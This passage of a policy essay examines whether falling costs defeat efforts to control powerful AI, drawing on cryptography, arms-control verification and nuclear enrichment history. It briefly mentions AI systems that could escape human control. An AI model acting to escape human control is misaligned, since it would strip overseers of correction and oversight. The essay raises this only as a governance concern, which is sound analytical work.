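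The government later lifted the restriction on Fable and let selected partners use Mythos, according to Business Standard's *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism*. The column points out that such an order works only if the companies comply, the technology doesn't leak and nobody replicates it. Falling costs make the last two assumptions less likely to hold, but the Fable restriction was too brief to test them.

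### Why powerful AI gets cheap

Felix Choussat explains the falling price in more detail in an essay on the web forum LessWrong. He distinguishes the cost of building the newest AI from the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance. The first can rise while the second falls, because a better algorithm helps large and small developers in different ways.

Suppose training an AI with some dangerous ability takes 1,000 chips, and someone finds a method that needs only 100. Developers with 100 chips can now build it, but a developer with 1,000 chips has 900 to spare and can use them to train something more capable. The developers with the most compute are therefore likely to discover each dangerous ability first, and for a while nobody else has enough compute to build it. Choussat calls this interval a nonproliferation window, and governments can use it to find out how dangerous the ability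 is before it spreads.

His main example is an AI that could match human experts across the sciences, including those who know how to make biological weapons. He uses an earlier estimate that training one would need about 10³⁵ FLOP, billions of times the compute behind GPT-4, a leading model of 2023. He projects that the effective compute a dollar buys will roughly triple each year. At that rate, a leading company could afford the training run by the early 2030s, and the price would fall to a few million dollars by the end of that decade. The fall slows around 2040 because he caps the total gains at about 250-fold from hardware and 10,000-fold from algorithms.

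A forecast that spans so many orders of magnitude isn't much use for predicting dates. Choussat treats 10³⁵ FLOP as an upper bound, since human scientists learn to write papers without reading billions of them. Some of the relevant work has also come sooner than forecast. Foreign Affairs' *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026) reports that researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute have used AI to generate new viruses that infect and kill bacteria. But the argument for a temporary window requires only that the price fall.

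Cheap entry also makes theft more likely, because every new developer is another target. If each developer had a 5% chance of having its model stolen in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one theft would be 14% with three developers and 79% with 30. Newcomers may also be less well protected, since a start-up can't defend itself against a foreign intelligence service as a government project might. In 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within a week someone had posted it on a public forum.

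A leak is also very hard to reverse. Choussat recalls that hackers stole a tool for breaking into Windows from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and published it in 2017. The agency had a month's warning to help Microsoft prepare a fix, but attackers still used the tool to cause more than $10 billion in damage.

### The comparison with cryptography

Choussat thinks cryptography is a better guide to AI than nuclear weapons are. Both AI and encryption are software with strategic uses, expensive to design and almost free to copy. During the Second World War, the US Navy paid about $50,000 (around $1 million today) for each Bombe, a machine for breaking German ciphers. Later cryptographic work needed mainframe computers that cost millions. Few organisations could afford them, and the American government kept a near-monopoly for about three decades.

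In the late 1970s, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published RSA, a method of encryption that doesn't require the two sides to share a secret key beforehand. The government could no longer keep the method secret, but most people couldn't use it until the early 1990s, when consumer computers became powerful enough to run it. The wait almost bankrupted the company selling RSA. Once personal computers were fast enough and the internet could carry the software across borders, the export controls that Vermeer describes could do little to stop it from spreading.

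That delay of more than a decade is good evidence for Choussat's claim that price matters. The method was public, but the cost of computing kept it out of general use. However, the US government wasn't trying to ration computers, which people were buying for many other reasons. Advanced AI chips, by contrast, come from a few suppliers, and governments restrict their sale. The comparison therefore fits copying a finished model, or training a modest one on ordinary hardware, better than it fits training a new frontier model.

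Choussat also points out that encryption mostly protects people, so its spread after control failed did more good than harm. If computers had instead made it cheap to break every code, banks and governments would have become less secure each year, and the failure of control would have been a disaster. AI can help both attackers and defenders, so the history of encryption shows that a monopoly on software can collapse, but not how bad the collapse would be.

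Choussat agrees with Sytsma that export controls and secrecy only buy time, but he wants governments to use the time differently. He argues that any permanent solution needs active enforcement against others who would build the technology, and he suggests that the United States and China form a coalition to keep superintelligence from everyone else. This is close to the first view, but it adds a deadline for setting up the regime.

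### More entrants and harder agreements

Falling entry costs also make it harder to agree on rules. *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper by Ali Dasdan, traces coordination failures to five conditions: there are several independent actors, each one's choice can harm the rest, each gains by defecting whatever the others do, everyone would be better off if all held back, and enforcement is difficult. Cheaper entry worsens the first and last of these conditions by adding actors and making enforcement harder.

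The paper's main evidence is the war between Russia and Ukraine. Both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks about regulating such weapons. The example shows how fast a cheap weapon can multiply once states want it, but it can't show that the low price prevented an agreement, because two countries fighting for territory would probably have refused to limit an expensive weapon too.

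A separate model, by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, supports the claim that the number of competitors matters. In it, firms race to build AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks, and each divides its resources between speed and safety. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that when more firms enter, each devotes a larger share to speed, and the risk of disaster rises. Firms may keep racing even when they expect the result to be bad on balance, because they would suffer from a rival's disaster anyway and might as well try to win.

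That result concerns the leaders, who are still few because building the newest AI costs so much. We can infer little from it about the hundreds or thousands of actors who might later acquire a copy. Kyle Chan, writing for the Brookings Institution, asks whether cooperation between the United States and China would be enough to stop misuse by non-state groups, or whether other countries would have to take part. He notes that people can already use frontier models for a few hundred dollars. A model's owner can cut off people who rent it, but not people who hold their own copies. Once non-state groups have copies, stopping misuse may require the cooperation of every government with such a group on its territory.

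### Moving control to later inputs

Sytsma would use the delay that controls create to prepare to enforce rules on the inputs needed to turn a capability into a harm. These inputs may stay scarce after AI models become common, because copying a file doesn't create more of them.

Biology is the best-developed example. One of the nine measures in RAND's (2026) strategy against AI-aided biological attacks would expand the screening of customers and orders for materials that can go into a biological weapon. This is control at the point of use for AI, but it works much like control at the source for the materials, because the enforcer can deal with the sellers instead of finding everyone who has a model.

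Most of the other measures don't concern materials. Three restrict dangerous information and AI tools, including open-weight models. Three aim to deter attackers through early warning, tracing attacks to their source and responding quickly to outbreaks. The last two watch for misuse of AI and share warnings between companies and governments. RAND's biosecurity researchers therefore want to keep controls on models as one of several weaker barriers, so that an attacker who gets past one may fail at another.

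Cutting off materials and information may stop a lone person with little money or training. A state or a rich group can often work around such restrictions, so the strategy against them relies more on raising the cost of an attack and the chance of getting caught. For instance, someone's questions to a chatbot and their order for laboratory equipment might each look harmless alone but alarming to an investigator who sees both. No single company or government has all of that information.

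### Whether a delay is enough

Supporters of control at the source can accept all of this and still argue that a delay may be enough. If a country expects to have better defences in five years, it only needs to keep a capability scarce until then. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend extending the American lead over China to gain time for managing the risks and more leverage in negotiations. They also recommend investing in technologies that help society withstand disruptions from AI. An article in *Foreign Affairs* similarly treats the short period before rivals catch up as an opportunity, provided the government can quickly turn new discoveries into security capabilities.

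Sytsma would agree that a delay is worth having. The disagreement is about whether the delay will be long enough and whether anyone will use it. In the earlier example, the regime failed after 2.2 years. If the defences took five years to build, a control would have to raise the initial price about 22-fold to keep the regime working until then. Each extra year of preparation triples the required increase, so defences that took six years would need a rise of about 66-fold.

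This makes starting early much more valuable than tightening controls later. RAND warns that some of its biological safeguards will take years to build and test, and that several will lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone. Waiting for undeniable proof of the danger could use up the time gained through export controls.

### Whether the newest capability matters more

Another reply is that copies of old systems matter less than Sytsma's model suggests, because the leaders will have moved on. The column in The Indian Express argues that AI can help build better AI, so a leader's advantage may compound before cheap copies reach anyone else. A country that gets last year's system for almost nothing could still fall further behind. Sytsma's separate report, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, examines how a temporary lead might turn into lasting economic dominance.

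The strength of this reply depends on the danger. A contest between states often depends on how their abilities compare, so an old model may be nearly worthless against a new one. But a terrorist group doesn't have to outperform a leading laboratory. If a model provides enough help to make a pathogen, it remains dangerous after better models appear.

The leaders' newer models might still protect against the older ones. This seems plausible in cybersecurity, because defenders can use a better model to find and repair flaws before others exploit them. Foreign Affairs reports that two security firms have already used AI to find vulnerabilities in PHP, software used by an estimated 70% of the world's websites. But somebody then has to install the repairs, and the stolen Windows tool caused enormous damage even after its owner had warned Microsoft.

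Defence looks harder in biology. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are pessimistic about plans that rely on defensive technology, because biological weapons seem much easier to build than to defend against. A better model might help design a vaccine within days, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to millions while the disease spread. Regulating only the current leaders would leave out many of the actors who could cause this kind of harm.

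### Whether later inputs are easier to control

Moving control to later inputs works only if one of them is scarce, and sometimes the scarce input has been knowledge. Choussat describes how the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent millions of dollars on producing anthrax but grew a vaccine strain that was harmless to people. The cult had money and equipment but lacked an expert who could have spotted the mistake. A capable AI model might provide that expertise.

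Materials can become less scarce too. In the early 2000s, scientists recreated the polio virus from its published genome, without a sample of the virus. Choussat worries that an AI model could teach someone to make DNA that a screened supplier would refuse to sell. Such work still takes equipment and skill, so screening may continue to stop amateurs, but the price of the controlled input may also fall. Sytsma claims only that such inputs may stay scarce for longer than the models do.

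A cyberattack may require no special material that governments could control. The attacker needs a computer, a connection and a target with a flaw, so the remaining measures are mostly fixing flaws, monitoring and arresting attackers. Enforcement against users has a mixed record online. American authorities closed Silk Road, a market for illegal drugs, in 2013 and arrested its founder, but the sellers moved to other sites.

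Running a model also takes resources. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the effects of withholding open weights, notes that differences in compute, expertise, language, licensing and organisation can keep actors unequal after a model is released. A group with one copy and a few chips can't do everything that a company with thousands can. It might therefore remain possible to control large-scale use after it is no longer possible to control possession, though this helps little against a harm that needs only a few good answers from a model.

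The later inputs matter least to people who fear the AI system itself, as Scher and colleagues do. Screening laboratory orders does not stop anyone from building superintelligence, so people with this concern would have to keep controlling chips and research even if falling costs made that harder every year.

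## The case that motives and visibility matter more than cost

In the first two positions, control depends on a high entry cost. The third rests on two separate arguments, one about whether states can check on each other without exposing their own secrets and the other about how few governments wanted nuclear weapons.

Washington and Moscow failed to limit anti-satellite weapons. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on how many states could build a weapon or what it costs them to start.

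### What inspectors can see and what they learn

An arms control agreement has to give each side enough information to detect cheating, but information about a weapon also helps a rival who might attack it. Vaynman and Volpe argue that two properties of a technology affect how severe this tension is.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by whether the military version looks different, whether people develop it differently, whether armed forces deploy it in a recognisable way, and how long it would take to convert the civilian version. A battleship scores high because of its guns and armour. A uranium enrichment plant scores low because it can produce fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, and a satellite photograph won't show which. The harder it is to tell the uses apart, the more monitoring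 an agreement needs.

Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It depends on the range of uses and the cost of each extra unit, and it determines how much an inspection reveals. Suppose two states ban armed drones and inspect each other's drone factories. The inspectors could learn about weaknesses in other military drones and how many the other state could build in a war, and they would also see trade secrets. By contrast, an inspector at a nuclear power station learns a lot about the nuclear programme but very little about the army.

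Combining the two properties gives four predictions:

| Military and civilian uses | Breadth of use | Prediction | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | Best prospects, with several ways to verify | Long-range missiles since 1970, satellites before 1970 |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | Possible if inspectors get close access to a narrow range of activities | Nuclear technology, chemical weapons |
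| Easy to tell apart | Wide | Possible if states use their own intelligence or restrict inspections | Warships, aircraft, artillery |
| Hard to tell apart | Wide | Agreements fail | Cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites since 1970 |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a "dead zone" because any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would expose secrets whose loss outweighs the benefits of the agreement.

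### Testing the predictions on 24 technologies

To test this, Vaynman and Volpe tried to list every technology that modern states have used as a weapon or to carry one, and found 24. They wrote a case study of each and coded both properties as high or low. They split a technology into periods if its coding changed over time, which gave them 29 cases. They then examined what agreements states reached and searched negotiating records for signs that detection or secrecy had caused trouble.

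The study claims only that technology has an effect when all else is equal. It doesn't sort agreements by the number of parties, because that would have favoured one explanation in advance, so it can't show whether having few parties helps.

Both cases with the best predicted prospects produced agreements. Five cases fell in the dead zone: cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. The only agreement among these five was the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union secretly broke.

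Six cases involved technologies with narrow uses that were hard to tell apart. States reached agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological technology, but not on early firearms, early long-range rockets or hypersonic vehicles.

The largest group, with 16 cases, contains widely used technologies whose military versions are easy to recognise. States limited many of them, in eight instances without any agreed monitoring. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, for example, had no inspections because intelligence services could recognise a warship under construction. Where states needed closer inspection, they restricted it, as in the Korean armistice, which let inspectors count weapons only at designated ports of entry.

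A defeated country has less choice about what it reveals. After the First World War, Allied inspectors had free access to German industry but still struggled to tell civilian machinery from military. One firm, Rhein-Metall, made artillery while claiming to do railway work.

Long-range rockets are the most useful comparison, because the parties and the high cost stayed the same while the outcome changed. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of nuclear missiles and bombers. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force, so Washington wanted to inspect factories and each rocket before launch. Moscow refused. By the early 1970s missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still stood on open pads for days before launch. Washington stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

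The weapons were still expensive. In 2022 dollars, each American Titan II missile cost about $20.7 million and each hardened site another $78 million. But spy satellites had improved, and the Soviet Union had caught up in missile numbers. In 1964 it had expected to catch up soon, which was a good reason to refuse a freeze regardless of how distinguishable the rockets were. The comparison is therefore strong evidence that something besides cost mattered, but weaker evidence that it was distinguishability.

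Peaceful and military nuclear programs were also hard to tell apart, and states solved this problem with inspectors. A 1963 American intelligence estimate described the early stages of the plutonium route to a bomb as "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) left enrichment and plutonium extraction legal for everyone, and relied on the IAEA to check what countries did with the material. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal their nuclear industry's secrets, but they raised no wider military concern. They also saw an advantage in letting the Soviets confirm that West Germany wasn't building a bomb, since the Soviets might attack if they suspected it was.

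### The anti-satellite talks

In space, agreement became harder over time. Early satellites did few things, and American analysts could usually work out what each Soviet satellite was for. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 therefore banned nuclear weapons in orbit without requiring inspections. American officials had considered inspecting launches but feared that the Soviets would then ask to inspect American spy satellites. They also thought cheating unlikely, because missiles were a cheaper and better way to deliver a warhead.

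During the 1970s spacecraft became able to manoeuvre and dock, abilities that can be used to wreck a satellite as well as repair it. Armies began to use satellites for navigation and targeting, and companies used them for shipping and surveying. By Vaynman and Volpe's coding, space technology had moved from the best of the four groups to the worst.

The Soviet Union was testing anti-satellite weapons by the mid-1970s. In 1978 the Carter administration decided to seek a verifiable ban on such weapons, and talks with the Soviets opened in Helsinki that June. The two countries had already agreed not to interfere with each other's spy satellites, but The Press (1978), a New Zealand newspaper, reported that this agreement did not protect most of the 1,500 military satellites launched so far.

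Senior American officials recognised that verification would be extremely difficult, because so many space systems built for other purposes could serve as weapons. The Soviets repeatedly asked to add the Space Shuttle, which was due to fly within a few years, to the list of banned weapons. The Americans considered it a civilian vehicle and refused, but they couldn't devise a way for Moscow to check that it would never attack a satellite. They also suspected that some Soviet satellites carried hidden weapons.

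The talks adjourned without agreement in June 1979, after three rounds. That same month the two governments signed SALT II, which limited long-range missiles. Relations collapsed over Afghanistan only in December, too late to explain the deadlock. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *USSR -- and US -- work on satellite-killers*, the Soviet Union then resumed testing and the US Air Force went ahead with a weapon of its own.

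In the early 1980s the Soviet Union proposed new treaties and the United States rejected them. Reagan (1984) explained his administration's reasons in a report to Congress, arguing that any country could use docking practice in orbit as cover for developing a craft that blew up next to someone else's satellite. He also argued that nobody could verify a complete ban, and that letting Soviet inspectors examine American space systems might expose sensitive information and harm civilian uses of space.

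The two sides tried again after a summit in Geneva in 1985. American officials stressed the importance of on-site inspection but wouldn't accept the risks of allowing it. The talks had produced nothing by 1989. But the same governments agreed to detailed inspections for intermediate-range missiles in 1987 and for strategic missiles in 1991.

This is a problem for the simple claim that having few parties makes agreement possible. The two governments managed to limit one expensive weapon but not another in the same years, so neither the number of parties nor the state of their relations explains the difference. Scharre and Lamberth's fuller account can still be right, because it says agreement also requires a clear line and a way to check compliance. The number of parties may still matter, since 20 states with such weapons might have found agreement even harder.

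Verification may also have been partly an excuse. In a separate White House paper, Reagan asked Congress to lift its moratorium on testing the American weapon against objects in space. The Soviets had the only operational anti-satellite weapon, and he wanted one to deter them from using it. A government that wants a weapon has reason to stress how hard a ban would be to verify. But Carter's officials had seen the same difficulty while trying to get a ban. So visibility probably did matter in 1978, but its effect in the 1980s is hard to separate from that of American motives, and the cost of entry explains very little in either case.

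### Whether states wanted the bomb

In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote that no country able to make nuclear weapons had yet resisted the temptation to do so. Carl Robichaud, who has spent years funding work on nuclear security, quotes him in an essay for the magazine Asterisk as an example of most forecasters' mistaken assumption that the barriers were technical. Robichaud argues that only nine states have the bomb because the vast majority of states weighed the benefits and drawbacks and decided against it.

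Kennedy's warning about the spread of nuclear weapons drew on a secret Pentagon study, which named eight countries that might have them by 1973. China, India, Israel and South Africa eventually built them, but Australia, Japan, Sweden and West Germany did not. Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* lists the last four, along with Switzerland, among the countries whose programmes never got beyond exploration, apparently because they lacked a clear motive. Pakistan and North Korea, which were much poorer, built nuclear weapons. Wealth and industry therefore did not decide which countries became nuclear powers.

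The Asterisk essay gives several reasons why so many governments decided against the bomb. The United States promised to defend allies that went without it, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions within its own bloc. After India's test in 1974, exporters tightened their controls. States that cheated risked sanctions or military attack, as when Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Alliances make a bomb less valuable to a country, while export controls and threats make it harder and riskier to build one.

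Robichaud suspects that a norm against acquiring the bomb mattered even more. Regional treaties helped sustain that norm. All 33 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean eventually signed one that bans nuclear weapons from the region. Each country could assure its neighbours by joining that it wasn't starting an arms race, so they had less reason to start one.

The norm spread alongside the guarantees and controls, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. A government that gives up the bomb under pressure may also say it acted on principle. Montgomery concedes that a lack of motivation is inherently hard to study. The "exploration" category also covers very different efforts, since Sweden's programme was much more advanced than Japan's early research.

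Montgomery considers a country's ability to build a bomb as well as its motives. Suppliers transferred sensitive nuclear technology at least 14 times between 1958 and 2002, with limited success. A blueprint leaves out much of what its designers know from practice, and a country without precision engineering may be unable to use it. Governments dominated by one ruler seem to pursue the bomb more often than others but succeed less often, partly because they run their programmes badly.

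That finding makes the argument from demand less reassuring. If some of the governments that most want a weapon are the worst at building it, technical difficulty has been stopping governments that guarantees and norms failed to persuade. A simpler technology would remove that protection even if demand stayed the same.

### How far cost comes apart from the rest

Demand can respond to cost, too. Suppose a bomb is worth 5 units to a government and would cost 3 to build. The government would also lose 1 to sanctions and 2 from the departure of an ally. The total is 6, so it stays out. If the building cost halves, the total falls to 4.5 and the government goes ahead. It would also go ahead at the original building cost if the ally were leaving regardless, because the total would then be 4. Neither cost nor motive alone explains why this government stayed out.

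The Pentagon study made the same connection, predicting that many more countries would go nuclear after 1973 because the cost might fall by a factor of two to five. The best evidence against that prediction is the group of about two dozen countries that, according to the Asterisk essay, keep some capacity to build the bomb as a hedge. They have already paid much of the cost and would have to spend less than a newcomer, but they still haven't built one. For these countries, at least, politics seems to matter more than engineering.

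Cost and visibility are also related. Expensive plants are often large, which makes them easier to find. Vaynman and Volpe also include the cost of an extra unit in their measure of integration, so cheap technologies are more likely to count as widely used. They argue that drones spread because commercial competition made small ones cheap, which encouraged armies and industries to find new uses for them. A falling price can therefore make an agreement harder to verify even if the number of parties stays the same. Supporters of the second position could add this to their case.

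Cost and visibility do not always go together. States have reached agreements limiting machine guns and modern rifles, even though these are cheap. They have no such agreements on advanced satellites and hypersonic vehicles that serve as weapons, which are expensive. These cases suggest that visibility has some effect of its own, though other factors made a deal on hypersonic vehicles unattractive.

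The results also depend on the judgement of Vaynman and Volpe, who built the theory, did the coding and decided how much weight each feature deserved. Where they predict modest prospects, almost any outcome can fit. They count both the nuclear agreements and the failed missile freeze of 1964 as strong support for the same prediction. Neither the Outer Space Treaty nor the biological weapons convention provides for inspections, but they treat the first as a success, because states could see enough on their own, and the second as flawed, because states couldn't. This reading is consistent, but it uses the theory to interpret the evidence for the theory. The case studies are more convincing than the overall tally, particularly where negotiators privately complained about verification.

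### Matching the inspection to the technology

Someone designing an agreement should ask what an inspector needs to see and what else the inspector would see while looking. If military versions of the technology are easy to recognise, satellites and spies may be enough. Otherwise, inspectors have to enter the site, and states will accept that only if it is fairly isolated from everything else they want to hide.

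An agreement can also limit what inspectors learn. In 1965 the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission described how inspectors might check a centrifuge enrichment plant. They would have continuous access to the outside of the buildings and would measure the electricity and uranium going in and the uranium coming out. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed intrusive inspections but ended them after a set period.

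These difficulties matter most when states limit themselves. A supplier that refuses to sell something doesn't have to open its own factories to a rival. Vaynman and Volpe place semiconductors among the widely used technologies whose military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart, but the United States has still been able to restrict chip exports. In this respect, too, controlling a scarce input is easier than maintaining a mutual limit.

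If demand for weapons matters more than their cost, reassurance may be worth funding as well as barriers. A security guarantee can be expensive for the country that gives it, but it may persuade another country not to pursue a nuclear programme that inspectors would otherwise have to find. Guarantees work on governments that fear an attack, but they have no effect on terrorist groups, and norms have little. Both tools therefore become less useful as falling costs bring such groups within reach of a weapon.

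### Data centres and finished models

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone. They expect military AI to look like civilian AI, with any sign of its purpose hidden in the code. To identify that purpose, inspectors would need access to the inner workings of systems used throughout the armed forces and the economy, and states would refuse. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that attempts to control military AI face insurmountable obstacles. They suggest regulating how states use it, since others can observe the effects, although this means responding only after the damage is done.

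That seems right for finished models. A copy fits on a few disks. The same model can help a hospital or an army, and switching it from one use to the other may take only new instructions.

Large data centres are hard to hide, but finding one doesn't show whether its owner is using it for good or ill, as the Asterisk essay pointed out in 2023. An American official drew a similar distinction about nuclear plants in 1967, arguing that intelligence could often locate them but only inspection could show what went on inside.

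How much this matters depends on the rule. A ban on military AI would require inspectors to tell a military project from a civilian one. A limit on all large training runs, like the one Scher and colleagues propose, would apply to both, so inspectors would only have to tell a forbidden run from permitted computing. Robichaud notes that people worried about AI safety fear a powerful civilian system as much as a military one, so the broader rule also fits their concerns better.

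Secrecy would remain a problem, because a data centre may hold both a company's best algorithms and its customers' data. If inspectors can measure the size of a training run from its power use and network traffic, much as they might check an enrichment plant from outside, data centres could be about as easy to inspect as nuclear plants. But if inspectors have to read the code, data centres belong in the dead zone with the models.

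Motives may be harder to change for AI than for nuclear weapons. Most governments could do without nuclear weapons with little harm to their economies, whereas AI could bring large benefits to nearly everyone. Robichaud therefore hopes for narrower norms against deploying systems that have clear routes to misuse or could escape human control.

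## Nuclear weapons: did cheaper enrichment bring more nuclear states?

The number of nuclear-armed states has risen only from five in 1964 to nine today, a slower spread than we would expect if a lower entry cost brought in more entrants. Making the plutonium or enriched uranium is the hardest part of building a bomb. Within about twenty years of the first bomb, enriching uranium went from something only a very rich state could attempt to something many governments could probably manage.

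### How much cheaper enrichment became

Kemp (2014) compares two uranium enrichment plants in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, in a passage that Milan (2025) reproduces in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*. The wartime plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, employed about 12,000 people at its peak, covered 44 acres under a single roof and, by 1945, used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, engineers could enrich uranium with gas centrifuges instead. A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that made enough enriched uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator. Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks such a plant might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

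The comparison slightly overstates the fall in cost, because Oak Ridge was the first plant of its kind and could produce far more than one bomb's worth of uranium a year. The $20 million, roughly the price of one Titan II missile, also pays only for the enrichment plant. A government would still need the raw uranium, a working weapon and a way to deliver it. But the plant used to be the part that few governments could afford.

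American officials saw this coming. In *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*, the National Security Archive (2012), which publishes declassified government records, released several of their secret studies. In 1960 Union Carbide, a contractor to the US Atomic Energy Commission, reported that it would "not be too difficult" to build a small secret plant. The company estimated how long different kinds of country would need, and revised its figures four years later:

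| Kind of country | Examples | 1960 estimate | 1964 estimate, no knowledge of American work | 1964 estimate, some knowledge of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial | Germany, Sweden | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Intermediate | Israel, Brazil | 6.5 years | 9 years | 7 years |
| Non-industrial | Cuba, Egypt | 8 years, with help from an industrial country | Could not do it alone | 9 years, with foreign advisers and equipment |

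These were guesses, and the company later judged the first set too optimistic. But they suggest that the Commission could hope to gain two or three years from secrecy against a country with some industry of its own. Controls on advisers and equipment might have stopped the project altogether in a country with none.

In 1960, one Commission official thought 20 to 30 countries besides the leaders had the skills to develop centrifuges. The worry soon became public. Time's *Atoms at Retail* quoted Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee, who said the new machines had put weapons-grade material within reach of "not just a few but of many nations".

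### What happened in twenty countries

Kemp tested these predictions against the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that he and his colleagues had studied 21 programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran. He concluded that the technological barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s, and that there is now no way to stop countries from making centrifuges good enough for a weapons programme. The tools needed to make them were state of the art in the 1950s but are now ordinary.

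Accounts of the study differ slightly on how many countries succeeded on their own. Nextgov's *Expert* gives 14 that acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources", which Kemp thinks many or most of today's developing countries could match. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, writes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that 13 of the twenty did it without outside help and that several of the others could have managed alone. The counts may differ because a country could succeed with few resources and still have had some outside help.

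In both counts, a country succeeds if it has centrifuges, whether or not it builds a bomb. Italy and Sweden both count as successes, though neither built a weapon.

Kemp argues that the existing controls on supply would not have stopped the programmes he examined, and that governments should put more effort into addressing the reasons states want nuclear weapons. But he would keep the controls, because they make it harder to build high-performance centrifuges and to get the bomb by other routes, such as plutonium. Jenkins adds that a country that can't buy centrifuges has to develop its own and spend time fixing what goes wrong.

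### Whether anyone could design the weapon

Cheap enrichment would matter less if only experts with access to secrets could design a bomb. The American government tested whether others could do it in the Nth Country Experiment, named after the worry that some unknown "nth" country would be next to build one. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory hired three physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and had little or no experience of nuclear physics, and asked them to design a nuclear weapon from unclassified sources. They worked from May 1964 to April 1967.

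They produced a design that the laboratory considered "credible". According to the National Security Archive, the conclusion was that a government with limited resources could do the same, and one participant called the work "truly a do-it-yourself project".

It is hard to know how good the design was because the Energy Department removed the conclusions about its practicability before releasing the report. It also removed the list of what the three men had read. *Weekly Document 8* (2012), a post on a blog about the history of nuclear secrecy, points out that the men did not build anything, and that designing a bomb on paper is trivial compared with producing the material for one.

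Still, the experiment showed that secrecy about design was a weak barrier by the mid-1960s. The National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's* (2003) called access to the nuclear material the most significant remaining barrier, and centrifuges were lowering it.

### The forecasts and the count

Only two of the eight countries named in the 1963 Pentagon study had nuclear weapons ten years later. China tested a bomb in 1964 and Israel secretly built one in 1967. India followed in 1974, and South Africa did so later. Pakistan and North Korea, the two newest nuclear powers, weren't on the list.

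Forecasters then predicted too many nuclear states again. Within about a year of India's test, the Central Intelligence Agency named ten more countries that might build nuclear weapons, according to Carl Robichaud's essay in Asterisk. Only three more states have built them since, and one of those, South Africa, dismantled its six warheads in 1989. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine inherited Soviet weapons and gave them up in return for economic and security assistance.

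An earlier forecast underestimated how quickly a determined government could build a bomb, whereas the later ones overestimated how many governments would be determined to. In 1949 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb by mid-1953, but the first Soviet test came later in 1949.

Five states built nuclear weapons in the two decades up to 1964, or about one every four years. Five more have done so in the six decades since, or about one every twelve. The rate fell by two-thirds even as the minimum cost of making the material fell enormously. Ten cases are too few to establish a trend, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that cost was the main obstacle for most countries.

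Cheap enrichment also had little to do with most of the later entrants. Of the ten states that have built nuclear weapons, only Pakistan made its first bomb with uranium from centrifuges. If centrifuges had never worked, there might be eight nuclear-armed states today instead of nine, and Iran's programme would have been much harder to hide.

### Whom the controls held back

Kemp uses the argument from demand to explain why most countries that can enrich uranium don't build nuclear weapons, but his article doesn't test that argument. He leaves the reasons for restraint to other researchers.

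His count of successes doesn't show how much the controls achieved, either, because many of the countries in it didn't want a bomb. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation, argues that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea, which did want one, could not make centrifuges by themselves and depended on illicit purchases abroad. If that is right, supply controls affected the governments they were meant to.

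The histories of these programmes partly support this. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, recount that Iraq began a secret centrifuge programme in 1987, which floundered until several disaffected German engineers helped. Iraq was testing a centrifuge when war began in January 1991. Iran took 19 years to get from its first blueprints and parts, in 1987, to its first test of a complete set of linked centrifuges, in April 2006, although it suspended some of the work during negotiations. Union Carbide had estimated that a non-industrial country with foreign help would need nine years. Libya also bought equipment but never made a bomb with it.

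Kemp could reply that buying a centrifuge doesn't prove a country couldn't make one, since a government in a hurry will buy if it can. He also blames the failures in Libya, and possibly Iraq, on how those states were run, because a research programme needs competent managers as well as parts. But he accepts that barriers to technology can make such weaknesses worse. This fits Montgomery's finding about governments dominated by one ruler.

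Most plausibly, supply controls did little to stop competent states, most of which had decided against the bomb anyway, and delayed a few less competent ones that wanted it. Such a delay can be valuable. Britain and the United States persuaded Libya to dismantle its programme before it had produced anything, which they could not have done if the programme had worked quickly.

### Whom the rules bound and what inspectors watched

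As the technology spread, governments changed both the list of those they tried to bind and the things they tried to watch:

| Arrangement | Bound | Watched |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 (rejected) | Every state, under one international authority | Uranium and thorium from the mine onwards, and the plants that used them |
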